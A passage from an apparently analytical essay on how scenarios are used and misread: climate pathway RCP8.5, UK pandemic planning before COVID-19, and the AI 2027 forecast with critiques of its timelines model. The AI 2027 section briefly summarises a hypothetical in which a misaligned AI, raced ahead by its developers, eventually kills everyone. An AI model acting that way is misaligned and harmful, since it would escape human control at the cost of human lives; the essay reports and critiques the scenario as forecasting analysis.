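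The experiment could also test scenario planning combined with forecasts from a large crowd, a promising approach that RAND and Metaculus propose in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*. Policymakers could use the scenarios to rehearse difficult choices and the forecasts to judge how likely some events are, since the scenarios don't include probabilities and the forecasts cover only narrow questions. Officials who saw both might gain the wider view that Schoemaker's students did without inflating their probability estimates as Tetlock's experts did.

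## Climate policy: a high-emissions scenario read as a forecast

Climate scientists have used the same few scenarios for more than a decade, so their field shows what can happen to a scenario once other people use it, which one-day experiments can't show. The best known of these scenarios, RCP8.5, describes a future in which greenhouse gases have an added warming influence of 8.5 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface by 2100. Its designers intended it as a high-end input for climate models, but many users came to see it as the future to expect if governments did nothing.

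### A high input for climate models

A representative concentration pathway (RCP) is a path for the amount of greenhouse gas in the atmosphere over time. Climate modellers need such a path before they can simulate the future, and each simulation takes so much computing that they can run only a few. According to RealClimate (2026), a blog by climate scientists, the energy and economic modellers who produce emissions scenarios had no time to start from scratch. They first gave the climate modellers a small set of pathways that spanned 99 percent of published scenarios, and left the matching accounts of population, economic growth and technology for later.

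This was a reasonable way to study physics. Someone simulating rainfall in a much hotter world needs low, middle and high pathways, and has little reason to care whether the high one comes from burning coal or something else. But it also meant that climate scientists worked with RCP8.5 for years without thinking much about what would have to happen for it to come true.

*On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster) places RCP8.5 at about the 90th percentile of the "baseline" scenarios available at the time, which assume no additional effort to limit climate change. Other, equally plausible baselines had far lower emissions, some as low as those of RCP4.5, a pathway usually associated with moderate climate policy. *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* (Hausfather, 2019) points out that the designers attached no likelihood to any of the pathways. The 90th percentile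 is not a probability either, because modellers don't write scenarios at random. A team interested in coal might publish five coal-heavy scenarios, which would shift the percentiles without making those futures more likely.

### How it became "business as usual"

RCP8.5 was one of many possible outcomes without climate policy, and one of the worst, but the way researchers summarised the four RCPs made it easy to mistake for the expected one. *A framework for experimental scenarios of global change in marine systems*, a study of coral reefs, lists one pathway with ambitious emissions cuts, two with moderate cuts and a "business-as-usual" pathway, RCP8.5, with no future efforts to reduce emissions. Because RCP8.5 is the only pathway on that list without such efforts, a reader would naturally conclude that it is what happens without climate policy.

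Some descriptions were less accurate. In RCP8.5, global carbon dioxide emissions roughly triple by 2100, but *Analyzing climate change impacts on health, energy, water resources, and biodiversity sectors*, a study meant to inform South Korean policy, describes the scenario as the result if current emissions continue.

Senior scientists defended the label "business as usual" for RCP8.5 even after critics had challenged it. In 2021, Chris Field, a former co-chair of a working group of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, said it remained "100% accurate" to describe RCP8.5 as a business-as-usual pathway with no climate policies (quoted in Pielke, 2026, *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*). This is defensible if it means that RCP8.5 was one possible future without climate policy, but most readers would take "business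 as usual" to mean the expected future. The IPCC had already suggested dropping the term, according to Gavin Schmidt's *BAU wow wow* (2020). Schmidt was happy to see it go but thought the dispute over it "not very substantive".

The choice of label matters in practice when people use RCP8.5 to measure what climate policy achieves. Revkin's *The Old Worst-Case CO₂ Emissions Track Has Long Been History* excerpts an essay in which the energy analyst Michael Liebreich accuses the US National Climate Assessments, the federal government's official climate reports, of calculating the benefits of action by comparing RCP8.5 with RCP4.5. Liebreich also found 105,000 papers on Google Scholar that mention RCP8.5. He suspects that most use it inappropriately, but this is a guess, and many may mention it only as a high case.

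### The argument about coal

The main objection to RCP8.5 is the amount of coal it requires. In the scenario, coal use grows about fivefold by 2100, and people turn coal into vehicle fuel when oil runs short. In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for this. In AEI's *the battle for climate science and policy past and why it matters*, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. makes a similar point about the economic storyline behind SSP5-8.5, the updated version of RCP8.5. In that storyline, coal use per person grows sixfold by 2100, although actual use per person has long been roughly flat.

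Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters brought the objection to a wide audience in *Nature* in January 2020. They asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case, RCP8.5, as the most likely outcome, and argued that it became less plausible every year as clean energy got cheaper and coal use levelled off. Hausfather and Ritchie had written in 2019 that business as usual would now lead to about 3 °C of warming by 2100, rather than 4 or 5 °C.

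Pielke and Ritchie blame the scientific community more directly. In *Systemic Misuse of Scenarios in Climate Research and Assessment* (2020), they argue that researchers had for more than a decade treated an unrealistic extreme as the world's most likely future without climate policy. They trace this partly to the competing demands of different disciplines, which led people to confuse pathways meant for exploration with pathways meant for policy. In *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (2021), they call the misuse one of the century's most significant failures of scientific integrity. A reply in *Climate Scenarios and Reality* (Issues in Science and Technology) called that charge "wildly off base".

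The critics also disagree about whether RCP8.5 was ever plausible. Pielke says it wasn't, and that neither climate policy nor cheap renewables made it implausible. Hausfather and colleagues think both sides are partly right. They estimate that the average published baseline would have led to about 3.5 °C of warming by 2100, compared with about 2.8 °C under today's policies, so technology and policy have lowered expected warming by about 0.7 °C. Using RCP8.5 as the starting point would put the reduction at 1.7 °C, more than twice as much.

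The 0.7 °C figure is uncertain because nobody can observe a world without climate policy, but it seems about right, since the International Energy Agency and the research group Climate Action Tracker independently expected 3.5 and 3.6 °C before the Paris Agreement of 2015. When the designers of RCP8.5 were working on it, global emissions had risen 30 percent in a decade, and Skeptical Science, a website that answers common climate myths, notes that many researchers then expected about 4 °C. In 2008 Pielke himself had co-written a critique that called the falls in carbon intensity assumed in baseline scenarios "optimistic at best". It was therefore reasonable to include a very high pathway, but it was a mistake to keep calling it business as usual as the evidence against that label accumulated.

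### Two defences

Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, replied that RCP8.5 was within 1 percent of the total carbon dioxide emitted by then. They also found that it best matched emissions out to mid-century under current and stated policies. Woodwell Climate Research Center's *"Worst case" CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk* gives this as a reason to use RCP8.5 as the best estimate of what will happen, as well as for worst cases.

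RCP8.5's match with past emissions is weak evidence about 2100, because the pathways start from the same historical emissions and take decades to separate. Among the newer pathways, two with much lower emissions match near-term totals better than SSP5-8.5 does. Global emissions have also since nearly stopped growing, while emissions in RCP8.5 keep rising.

Schwalm and colleagues are more convincing when they limit their claim to the next few decades, because the choice of pathway makes much less difference over that period. In the newest scenarios, the world passes 2 °C around 2050 if current policies continue and in the 2040s if governments abandon them, so a city planning its drains for 2045 could use either scenario. The gap is far larger for 3 °C, which arrives around 2110 if current policies continue and in the 2080s if governments abandon them.

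The other defence does not depend on RCP8.5 being likely. E&E News' *Worst climate scenario probably won't happen, scientists say* quotes Bob Kopp, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, who wants to know how models simulate a world 5 °C warmer. RCP8.5 reaches that warming by 2100, when most simulations stop. Lower emissions could produce the same warming later, in which case RCP8.5 would describe the danger correctly but date it too early.

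This is a good defence of RCP8.5 as a stress test, but a stress test and a forecast justify different spending. Suppose a coastal town can afford a sea wall one metre high today, and RCP8.5 implies it will need two metres by 2100. If the town treats RCP8.5 as a stress test, it might build one metre on foundations strong enough to carry a second. If it treats RCP8.5 as a forecast, it might borrow to build the full two metres now and have no money left for drains. The Thames flood plan follows the first approach by linking major works to measured changes rather than to the dates in one scenario.

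### Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

In 2000, about a decade before RCP8.5 appeared, the IPCC published an earlier set of emissions scenarios and declined to say which were more likely. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* the following year that policymakers cannot judge a risk without knowing how probable it is. He argued that if experts did not estimate the probabilities, users would make up their own, for example by treating every scenario as equally likely. He showed that under that assumption, the estimated chance of passing a dangerous level of warming depended heavily on which scenarios a user included.

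Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakićenović, who had helped write the scenarios, replied that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated measurements, and nobody can rerun the 21st century. They argued that future emissions depend on choices people have not yet made, and that population, income and technology influence one another. In their view, experts who assigned probabilities to such a future would hide the uncertainty behind false precision.

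The history of RCP8.5 supports Schneider's prediction about users. The designers gave no probabilities, and many readers supplied their own by treating the highest pathway as the most likely. Anchoring may have made this worse, since for years RCP8.5 was the first scenario people saw in many studies.

It's less clear that probabilities would have prevented the mistake. Readers could have learned that RCP8.5 was near the 90th percentile of baselines, which should have stopped anyone from calling it the expected outcome, but many never noticed. An official probability from 2011 would probably also have been too high, given what researchers then believed about coal. But a probability can be checked and revised, while the label "business as usual" stayed the same as the energy system moved away from the scenario. If a published probability had fallen from 10 percent to 1 percent, users would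 have known that something had changed.

Grübler and Nakićenović's strongest point was that a government deciding whether to cut emissions needs to know what is likely to happen if it acts and if it doesn't, rather than a forecast that already includes a guess about its decision. The coastal town can't control global emissions, so it needs one overall estimate that takes other countries' likely policies into account. Both could use probabilities, as long as the scientists said which policies they had assumed for each one.

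Researchers have since estimated such probabilities. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* compares the standard pathways with probabilistic projections from the research institute Resources for the Future. It puts the chance that emissions in 2100 will exceed those in SSP5-8.5 well below 1 percent. That estimate depends on the judgments behind the projections, but readers who had seen it would have found it hard to treat the scenario as business as usual. The IPCC's sixth assessment also described the likelihood of such high-emissions scenarios as low.

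### The newest scenarios

In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) set out the scenarios that climate models will use for the IPCC's next assessment. They call the emissions in SSP5-8.5 implausible, citing cheaper renewables, climate policy and recent emissions. In their new High scenario, governments roll back climate policy, nationalism revives and clean technology stalls. They designed its emissions to be "as high as plausible" and state that the scenario is not business as usual. The Medium scenario extends the policies in force in 2025, and they warn readers not to treat it as the most likely future either.

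Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the old and new pathways through the same simple climate model:

| Scenario | Carbon dioxide emitted in 2100 (billion tonnes) | Total emitted, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Median warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 | about 126 | about 7,600 | 4.7 °C |
| New High | 55 | 3,820 | 3.3 °C |
| New Medium | 34 | 2,814 | 2.9 °C |

Extreme warming remains possible with much less coal. In the High scenario, the chance of passing 4 °C by 2150 is about 60 percent, because emissions continue and the climate may be more sensitive than the median estimate. Planners can therefore test their defences against 4 °C of warming without assuming that coal use grows fivefold.

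Van Vuuren and colleagues still decline to give probabilities, arguing that the necessary judgments are not widely shared. But they define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood, and expect the highest and lowest scenarios to be less likely than those in between. This partly provides what Schneider wanted, although a user still can't tell whether High has a 2 percent chance or a 20 percent chance.

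Readers may already be treating the new emissions scenarios as forecasts. The scenario team released its emissions data on 1 September 2026. Pielke (2026) complains in *Fool Us Once* that a *New York Times* opinion article published three weeks later described the new scenarios as "forecasts". Hausfather, one of the article's two authors, had spent years explaining that RCP8.5 was not a forecast and had just warned readers against treating the Medium scenario as one. A busy minister can hardly be expected to keep the distinction in mind if an expert who has often explained it let the word into his own article.

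### Effects on policy

RCP8.5 attracted attention, and it worsened the judgment of those who mistook it for the expected future. It is harder to establish whether it changed what any government did. Pielke writes that governments and international organisations have built such scenarios into policy and regulation. That may well be true, but using RCP8.5 doesn't always mean misreading it, since a flood agency could properly use it to test a dam. To show that the misreading mattered, someone would have to find a decision that planners made only because they mistook RCP8.5 for the expected future.

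No clear example of such a plan has turned up. The South Korean study and the American assessments come closest because they were written to inform policy, but neither is a policy decision. The lack of an example is only weak evidence that no policy was affected, because the dispute has mostly been about research papers. Someone who checked coastal plans and building codes one by one might find an example.

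The misreading gave opponents of climate policy an easy target. In May 2026 President Trump declared that the United Nations' "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Trump's false claims about the IPCC and 'RCP8.5' climate scenario*, point out that the IPCC had made no such admission. Hausfather and Peters had warned in 2020 that presenting RCP8.5 as business as usual could set back efforts to limit warming. Trump would probably have attacked climate science anyway, but his claim was easier to believe because some scientists had spent years calling the worst case business as usual.

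## Pandemic planning before COVID-19

Nearly every expert expects pandemics, but nobody can predict when one will happen. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. British governments had prepared for years, with a national strategy, a stockpile of medicines and many exercises. In 2019 many people at home and abroad thought Britain was among the best-prepared countries. By June 2023 more than 225,000 people there had died with COVID-19.

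The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, is a public investigation that can compel witnesses to testify. Its *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Choosing the wrong scenario was one of three failures. Officials also left much of the follow-up undone after rehearsing a coronavirus outbreak, and ministers dropped the national strategy almost as soon as they needed it.

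### One worst case for each risk

Officials summarised each risk in the classified national risk assessment with a "reasonable worst-case scenario". They wrote two for infectious disease, one for an influenza pandemic and one for an outbreak of some other new disease, and gave them very different numbers.

| | People made ill | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case for pandemic influenza (2019) | 32.8 million | 820,000 |
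| Worst case for another new disease (2019) | 2,000 | 200 |
| Covid-19 in Britain, to June 2023 | Most of the population | More than 225,000 |

The figures for a new disease came from SARS, a coronavirus disease that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. In 2013 an expert committee had advised that a new infectious disease was likely to emerge, but that nobody could yet estimate anything more about it. The health department still used SARS as its only model, which implied to the rest of government that only influenza could cause a pandemic. An official who wanted to prepare for a coronavirus that spread as easily as flu had no scenario to cite.

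In 2010 Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to the previous year's mild swine flu pandemic, recorded unease that people might mistake worst cases for predictions, as many later did with RCP8.5. The 2019 assessment stated that it described scenarios, not predictions. That warning could do little good while planners had only one pandemic-scale scenario.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat that produced the assessments, told the inquiry that her staff lacked the capacity to write several pandemic scenarios. No government can plan separately for every disease, but one more scenario, about a new virus that spread easily, would have been enough to expose the gap.

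The health department's 2011 pandemic strategy had a more serious fault. It assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5 percent of those people would die without effective treatment, which comes to 837,500 deaths among the 67 million people in Britain in 2020. It said that containing a new virus would almost certainly be impossible, and that local measures to slow it could not be relied on even to buy time. The plan was therefore to treat the sick, cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks, and encourage healthy people to carry on as normal. When officials called Britain well prepared, they meant that it could manage deaths on this scale rather than prevent them.

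Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the inquiry that this was a much bigger error than planning for flu. He is probably right, though he had an interest in blaming a strategy he had inherited and had not replaced before the pandemic. Britain would also have had no mass testing, mass contact tracing or quarantine system if a new flu as deadly as the one in the scenario had arrived. The planners had some reason for their pessimism, because flu passes from one person to the next faster than SARS does. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, only "half" agreed with the criticism, since a government also needs a plan for when every attempt to stop a disease has failed.

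Mengesha and colleagues instead say the failure occurred because planners did not expect people without symptoms to spread the virus. Such spread distinguished COVID-19 from SARS, but not obviously from flu. Hallett's table of past pandemics lists widespread infection without symptoms in the influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968.

### Exercise Cygnus

The government rehearsed the influenza scenario in Exercise Cygnus, which ran from 18 to 20 October 2016, according to Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020). More than 950 people took part, from 13 government departments, the devolved governments, the health service, six prisons and eight of the 42 local partnerships that plan for emergencies. They worked through four simulated meetings of COBR, the centre that manages national crises. The scenario started in the seventh week of a pandemic that would affect up to half the population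 and cause between 200,000 and 400,000 extra deaths.

Starting Cygnus in week seven let its designers test hospitals, care homes and mortuaries under great strain, but participants could not practise stopping the virus because it had already spread. A ministerial statement of October 2020, reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament (2020), confirmed that Cygnus was not designed to identify ways of preventing widespread transmission or to consider other possible pandemics.

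The participants still found serious weaknesses. In the exercise report (published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023), the evaluators judged the command structures sound but the country's plans, policies and capability insufficient. Hospitals and care services could not find enough extra capacity. Organisations had planned separately, and people relied on their memories of swine flu instead of the written plans. The health service intended to free beds by moving patients into care homes, which would need a great deal of support to take them. Most of these findings would have applied to a coronavirus too, so an exercise about the wrong disease can still improve its participants' judgment.

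### What became of the 22 lessons

In February 2017 Theresa May, then prime minister, chaired a meeting of ministers that discussed the results of Cygnus. They agreed that the government should consider pandemics with different characteristics, examine whether non-essential workers ought to stay at home, and look at more radical ways to control transmission. But the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, which officials set up the next month, left all three tasks out of its work plan. If officials had done this work, Britain might have had the outline of a lockdown policy three years before it needed one.

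The exercise report contained 22 detailed lessons. In June 2020 officials counted eight as fully addressed, six as partially addressed and eight as still in progress, in a document that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) later released. The Department of Health and Social Care's public *Annex A* described actions on all 22 as having been "taken forward". Both descriptions can be true, but a hospital manager could not have learned from *Annex A* how much work remained.

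Even the count of eight completed lessons may be too high. Officials marked as complete the lessons on hospital surge capacity and on choosing which patients to treat, because they had written two internal briefing papers. They had not published either paper, and the health service was still writing the guidance for hospital staff.

Although its scenario was about influenza, Cygnus did lead to some useful preparations. Officials drafted an emergency bill for a flu pandemic, which became the initial basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020. They improved plans for handling large numbers of deaths. They also reviewed a set of "sleeping" research contracts, agreed in advance so that studies could start as soon as an outbreak did, and used one of them during Covid-19 to study communication with the public. How much harm these measures prevented is unknown.

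Shortages of staff and money held up much of the rest. Hammond warned in August 2017 that the health department had not committed enough resources. Operation Yellowhammer, the government's preparation for leaving the European Union without a deal, then competed for staff. The readiness board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, and by January 2020 its programme was more than two years late. Officials did credit Yellowhammer with making it easier to move staff between departments in an emergency. But Brexit, unlike the pandemic, had a legal deadline. This is a point in favour of dated scenarios, because a risk without a date can lose staff to other work every year, even when it is at the top of the risk register.

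Cygnus also gave false comfort. Hancock told the inquiry that he found it "reassuring" to learn that the board was dealing with the lessons. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, the inquiry's second report, on decisions made during the pandemic, found that all four of Britain's governments underestimated the threat in early 2020. The inquiry found that "misleading assurances" from the health department and a general belief that the country was well prepared had made this worse. This is good evidence for critics who say that planning documents create false confidence, although the confidence came from knowing that a plan existed, not from reading a vivid story.

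### Good scenarios with unfinished follow-up

British officials had rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak eight months before Cygnus. Exercise Alice, in February 2016, concerned MERS, a coronavirus disease first identified in Saudi Arabia in 2012 that killed about a third of known patients. In the scenario, three patients became 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. Participants discussed South Korea's outbreak of the year before, during which the authorities quarantined about 17,000 people. They agreed on 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing, a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary isolation.

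The health department did not assign the actions to anyone. Officials partly completed some of them, but they never produced the briefing paper or planned for quarantine. The association representing local councils did not learn of the exercise until 2022. Much of the advice was not new, since officials had been told after Exercise Shipshape, a 2003 SARS rehearsal, of the importance of contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment and a strategy for care homes.

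Completing the actions would probably have helped, but only to a limited extent, because a plan to trace 650 people does not cover tracing a million. The plan's main value might have been to make somebody ask what would happen if the outbreak grew beyond 50 cases.

Hurricane Pam, an exercise held in Louisiana in July 2004, is an example from outside public health. Federal, state and local officials planned for a slow, powerful storm that would flood New Orleans and force more than a million people to leave. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later. *A Failure of Initiative*, a 2006 report by a committee of the US House of Representatives, found that officials had not finished carrying out the lessons of Pam. They had postponed follow-up workshops for lack of money, and many of the plans were still drafts when the storm came. The exercise still helped, because rescue and medical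 teams used parts of those drafts. But the scenario was already about as accurate as a planner could hope for, and greater accuracy would not have provided the money for the workshops.

Crimson Contagion, which the US Department of Health and Human Services ran from January to August 2019, also came shortly before a real disaster. Its designers imagined a new flu that travellers brought from China, making 110 million Americans ill and killing 586,000. According to a draft report on the exercise, which the New York Times obtained and described in March 2020, federal agencies had been unsure who was in charge, states had struggled to request supplies, and American manufacturers could not have made enough protective equipment. All of these problems recurred within months. The draft was dated October 2019, and doctors in Wuhan noticed the first cases of Covid-19 in December. American officials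 therefore had about two months to act on the report, which was long enough to settle which agency was in charge but too short to build a factory. The British had more than three years to act on Cygnus.

### Plans that leaders set aside

When Covid-19 reached Britain, ministers virtually abandoned the 2011 strategy instead of adapting it. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist, told the inquiry that the government devised lockdown during the emergency, without guidelines for when to start it or a clear idea of what it would achieve.

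Ministers may have been right to drop the strategy, since following it would have meant letting the virus spread. The failure was discovering this during the pandemic instead of in an earlier review. Officials had noted in November 2018, and again a year later, that the strategy needed a "refresh", meaning minor changes. The delay mattered because a few days can make a large difference when infections are doubling quickly. Civil Service World reports that, according to modelling cited in the inquiry's second report, a lockdown on or just after 16 March 2020, instead of 23 March, would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave. Such figures depend on assumptions about how people would have behaved, and better plans might not have brought the lockdown forward by a full week.

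The United States had a plan that might have helped. In 2016, National Security Council staff wrote a playbook for the early response to dangerous new diseases, including coronaviruses. It listed questions for officials to ask and decisions for them to make at each stage. Politico reported in March 2020 that the Trump administration had not followed it, and officials replied that newer plans had replaced it. It would be hard to prove that the playbook would have changed the response, since a president can disregard even good questions and plans. But the playbook was complete and covered the right kind of disease, so neither a wider range of scenarios nor better follow-up would have solved the problem.

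### South Korea's rehearsal

On 17 December 2019, about two dozen South Korean infectious disease specialists discussed a scenario in which a family returned from China with an unknown pneumonia that spread to colleagues and medical staff. The specialists worked out how to identify the cause and test for it. South Korea confirmed its first case of Covid-19 on 20 January 2020. Reuters reported that March that one organiser attributed the resemblance to luck but said the exercise had saved much time in developing a test and finding cases.

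The exercise probably helped a little, but it took place only five weeks before the first case, and no country could have built a national testing system in that time. Scientists in Germany and Britain also had working tests in January without holding the same exercise. South Korea stood out because it could soon test many thousands of people a day.

South Korea had built its ability to test and trace after the 2015 MERS outbreak, which killed 38 people. Legislators gave health officials stronger powers to trace contacts, including access to phone location and payment records, and regulators gained a fast way to approve tests in an emergency. According to Hallett, the country also added isolation beds and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. On 27 January 2020, officials asked manufacturers to make test kits, and regulators approved the first one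 about a week later.

In Britain, by contrast, the head of Public Health England told the inquiry that nobody had taken steps to expand laboratory capacity before the pandemic, and that mass testing had never been part of the agency's plan. If British specialists had held the Korean exercise on the same day, they might have designed a test slightly sooner, but they would still have had too few laboratories to run it at scale. A rehearsal can help people use what they already have, but South Korea's larger advantage came from a real outbreak, which had frightened the country into passing laws and paying for laboratories.

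The two countries also differed in other ways, including when their first large outbreaks occurred and how readily people wore masks, so their death rates alone cannot show how many lives South Korea's preparations saved. Taiwan offers some further support. After its own experience of SARS, it too could expand testing quickly, and it quarantined contacts and restricted travel early.

### Preparedness scores and deaths

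In October 2019 researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first, Britain second and South Korea ninth. During the first two years of the pandemic, the United States and Britain had far more COVID-19 deaths per person than South Korea.

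Researchers soon tested the index on larger groups of countries. Abbey and colleagues (2020) compared the wealthy members of the OECD early in the pandemic and found that the index did not predict how well they responded. In *The Lancet*, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022) studied 177 countries up to September 2021 and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government and one another more had fewer infections.

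Supporters of the index answer that these comparisons can be unfair. Countries with good laboratories and careful records score well but also report more of their Covid-19 deaths, and many of them have older populations. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) therefore used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal years, and adjusted for age. They found that countries with higher scores had lower mortality. Some of these researchers helped build the index, which is a reason for caution, but the adjustments are sensible. They do not fully settle the dispute, because the *Lancet* study had also adjusted for age and unreported infections. That study measured infections and the risk to each infected person, while Ledesma and colleagues measured total deaths.

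The index seems useful for distinguishing a country with few laboratories from one with many, but of little use for predicting which well-equipped country will do best. A capability score cannot measure whether leaders will use that capability in time. Hallett also questions Britain's high ranking because the country was mainly prepared to carry out the 2011 strategy. A country can score well for having a plan even if the plan is to accept hundreds of thousands of deaths.

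### A remedy for each failure

Hallett recommends that governments avoid planning for the wrong event again by replacing the single worst case with a range of scenarios, considering how to prevent each emergency, and giving less weight to its estimated likelihood. Several officials told her that they now want general capabilities, such as testing that can expand quickly, instead of a plan for each disease. This approach would have helped in 2020, but an official who must prepare for many kinds of pandemic can spend less on each, and influenza remains the biggest predictable risk.

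Exercise Alice already had a good scenario, so a wider range of scenarios would not have helped it. To address unfinished follow-up, Hallett recommends that governments publish the findings of each exercise within three months and an action plan within six, which would let outsiders ask who was responsible for each action. She also wants ministers to reassess the emergency strategy at least every three years, with independent experts challenging it, so that ministers find out before an emergency whether they would be willing to follow it. Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, suggested printing an expiry date on such documents.

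Hallett also recommends a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. In January 2025 the government announced one for that autumn, led by senior ministers with thousands of participants, and promised to publish its findings (Parallel Parliament, 2025). It would be the first of its kind in nearly a decade. More frequent exercises are probably the least valuable of these reforms on their own, because Britain held many before 2020 and officials wrote reports more reliably than they acted on them. The published action plans should matter more, provided that someone outside government reads them and objects when deadlines are missed.

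## AI 2027: a dated scenario and its effect on the debate

Pandemic planners knew roughly what a pandemic would look like but not when one would come. Writers on advanced AI are unsure of both, yet in April 2025 five of them published *AI 2027*, a scenario that dates events by month (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It describes how AI companies could go from building unreliable assistants to building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, in about three years. The scenario reached people who don't read forecasting papers, but critics say it also led them to focus on one year.

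### A story written period by period

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, runs the AI Futures Project, a small research group. In a shorter 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, he anticipated sweeping controls on AI chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Eli Lifland, his co-author on *AI 2027*, ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative. Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean came from AI safety and policy work, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the team knew of no good scenario that followed events all the way through.

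The AI 2027 team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then discarded that draft and repeated the process. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play decision-makers in an invented crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. After finishing one ending, they wrote a more hopeful branch that started from roughly the same premises.

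Kokotajlo and colleagues say that *AI 2027* aims for predictive accuracy and is not a recommendation. Shell's planners never claimed accuracy for their scenarios. *AI 2027* is a forecast as well as a scenario, so it is fair to score its accuracy.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals trail it by three to nine months. OpenBrain builds AI systems that write software well, then uses them to speed up its own research into better AI. Inference Magazine's review, *AI 2027*, gives the dates and speeds from the research that accompanied the story:

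| Date | New system | Speed of AI research, compared with humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Superhuman coder, which does any coding task the company's best engineer can do, faster and more cheaply | 5 times |
| July 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher, as good as the company's best human researcher | 25 times |
| November 2027 | Superintelligent AI researcher, much better than the best human | 250 times |
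| April 2028 | Superintelligence | 2,000 times |

At 250 times the human pace, one day of research would bring as much progress as eight months does now. In the story, superintelligence arrives slightly sooner, around the end of 2027.

Meanwhile the United States and China begin an arms race. Each government takes control of its country's AI efforts, and the companies stop releasing their best systems, so most of the world learns what is happening only when a whistleblower goes to the *New York Times*. A committee of company leaders and politicians must then choose between keeping its lead over China and making sure the AI shares human aims. In the "race" ending, the committee continues development at full speed, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, it slows research and spends more on safety. Cures for diseases arrive quickly and most people live on a basic income,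 but a small group that controls the AI holds most of the power.

The reviewer at Inference Magazine accepts the first step, a superhuman coder, more readily than the later ones. In the scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of this coder in March 2027. But AI researchers mostly learn by running experiments, since ideas that work on small models often fail on large ones, and extra coders would have to share the same computer chips for those experiments. The reviewer therefore expects superhuman coders to make research between 20 percent and three times faster, instead of the scenario's five times. If that is right, the systems that follow would arrive later than the scenario says, because each one is needed to build the next.

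The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* answers a more general objection from the software developer Steve Newman. The authors had estimated that reaching superintelligence would take about a hundred years without help from AI and about one year with it. Newman objected that this requires nearly every part of the work to speed up, because if a tenth of it can't be sped up, the whole can never go more than ten times faster. The authors endorsed a reply by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who pointed out that once AI does everything better than the best human researchers, no task is left for slow humans. Greenblatt agreed that a shortage of computing power could still matter a great deal.

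Greenblatt's reply works for the later systems, but it assumes that companies have already built them. The superhuman coder is the only step anyone can extrapolate from existing data, and the figures of 25 and 250 are judgments about systems that nobody has built.

### Why the title says 2027

When the team started drafting in January 2024, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median year for AGI. By February 2025, two months before publication, his median had moved to 2028. The team considered shifting the story back a year, but rewriting it would have taken a lot of time without changing its implications. The year in the title was therefore the modal year, not the median. At publication, Kokotajlo's median was still 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

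AI 2027 included this in a footnote, but its introduction had no paragraph on the difference until November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

The gap between the two years comes partly from how the AI Futures Project built the story. It gives the example of a stock market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each of which might have a 30 percent chance of happening and slowing AI down. A writer who picks the most likely event at each point will leave out all three. Yet if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. A story built this way will therefore usually run too fast, even if its writer judges every step correctly, and few readers would guess this from a month-by-month narrative.

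### A physicist checks the model

The team also published a mathematical model of when the superhuman coder would arrive. In June 2025 a computational physicist writing under a pseudonym published a long critique of the model's code and assumptions.

The simpler of the model's two methods used *time horizons*, a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. An 80 percent time horizon of one hour means that the AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a skilled human an hour. Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, estimated when the horizon would become long enough for a superhuman coder. They started from a horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025 and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. They gave a probability of roughly 40 percent to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last.

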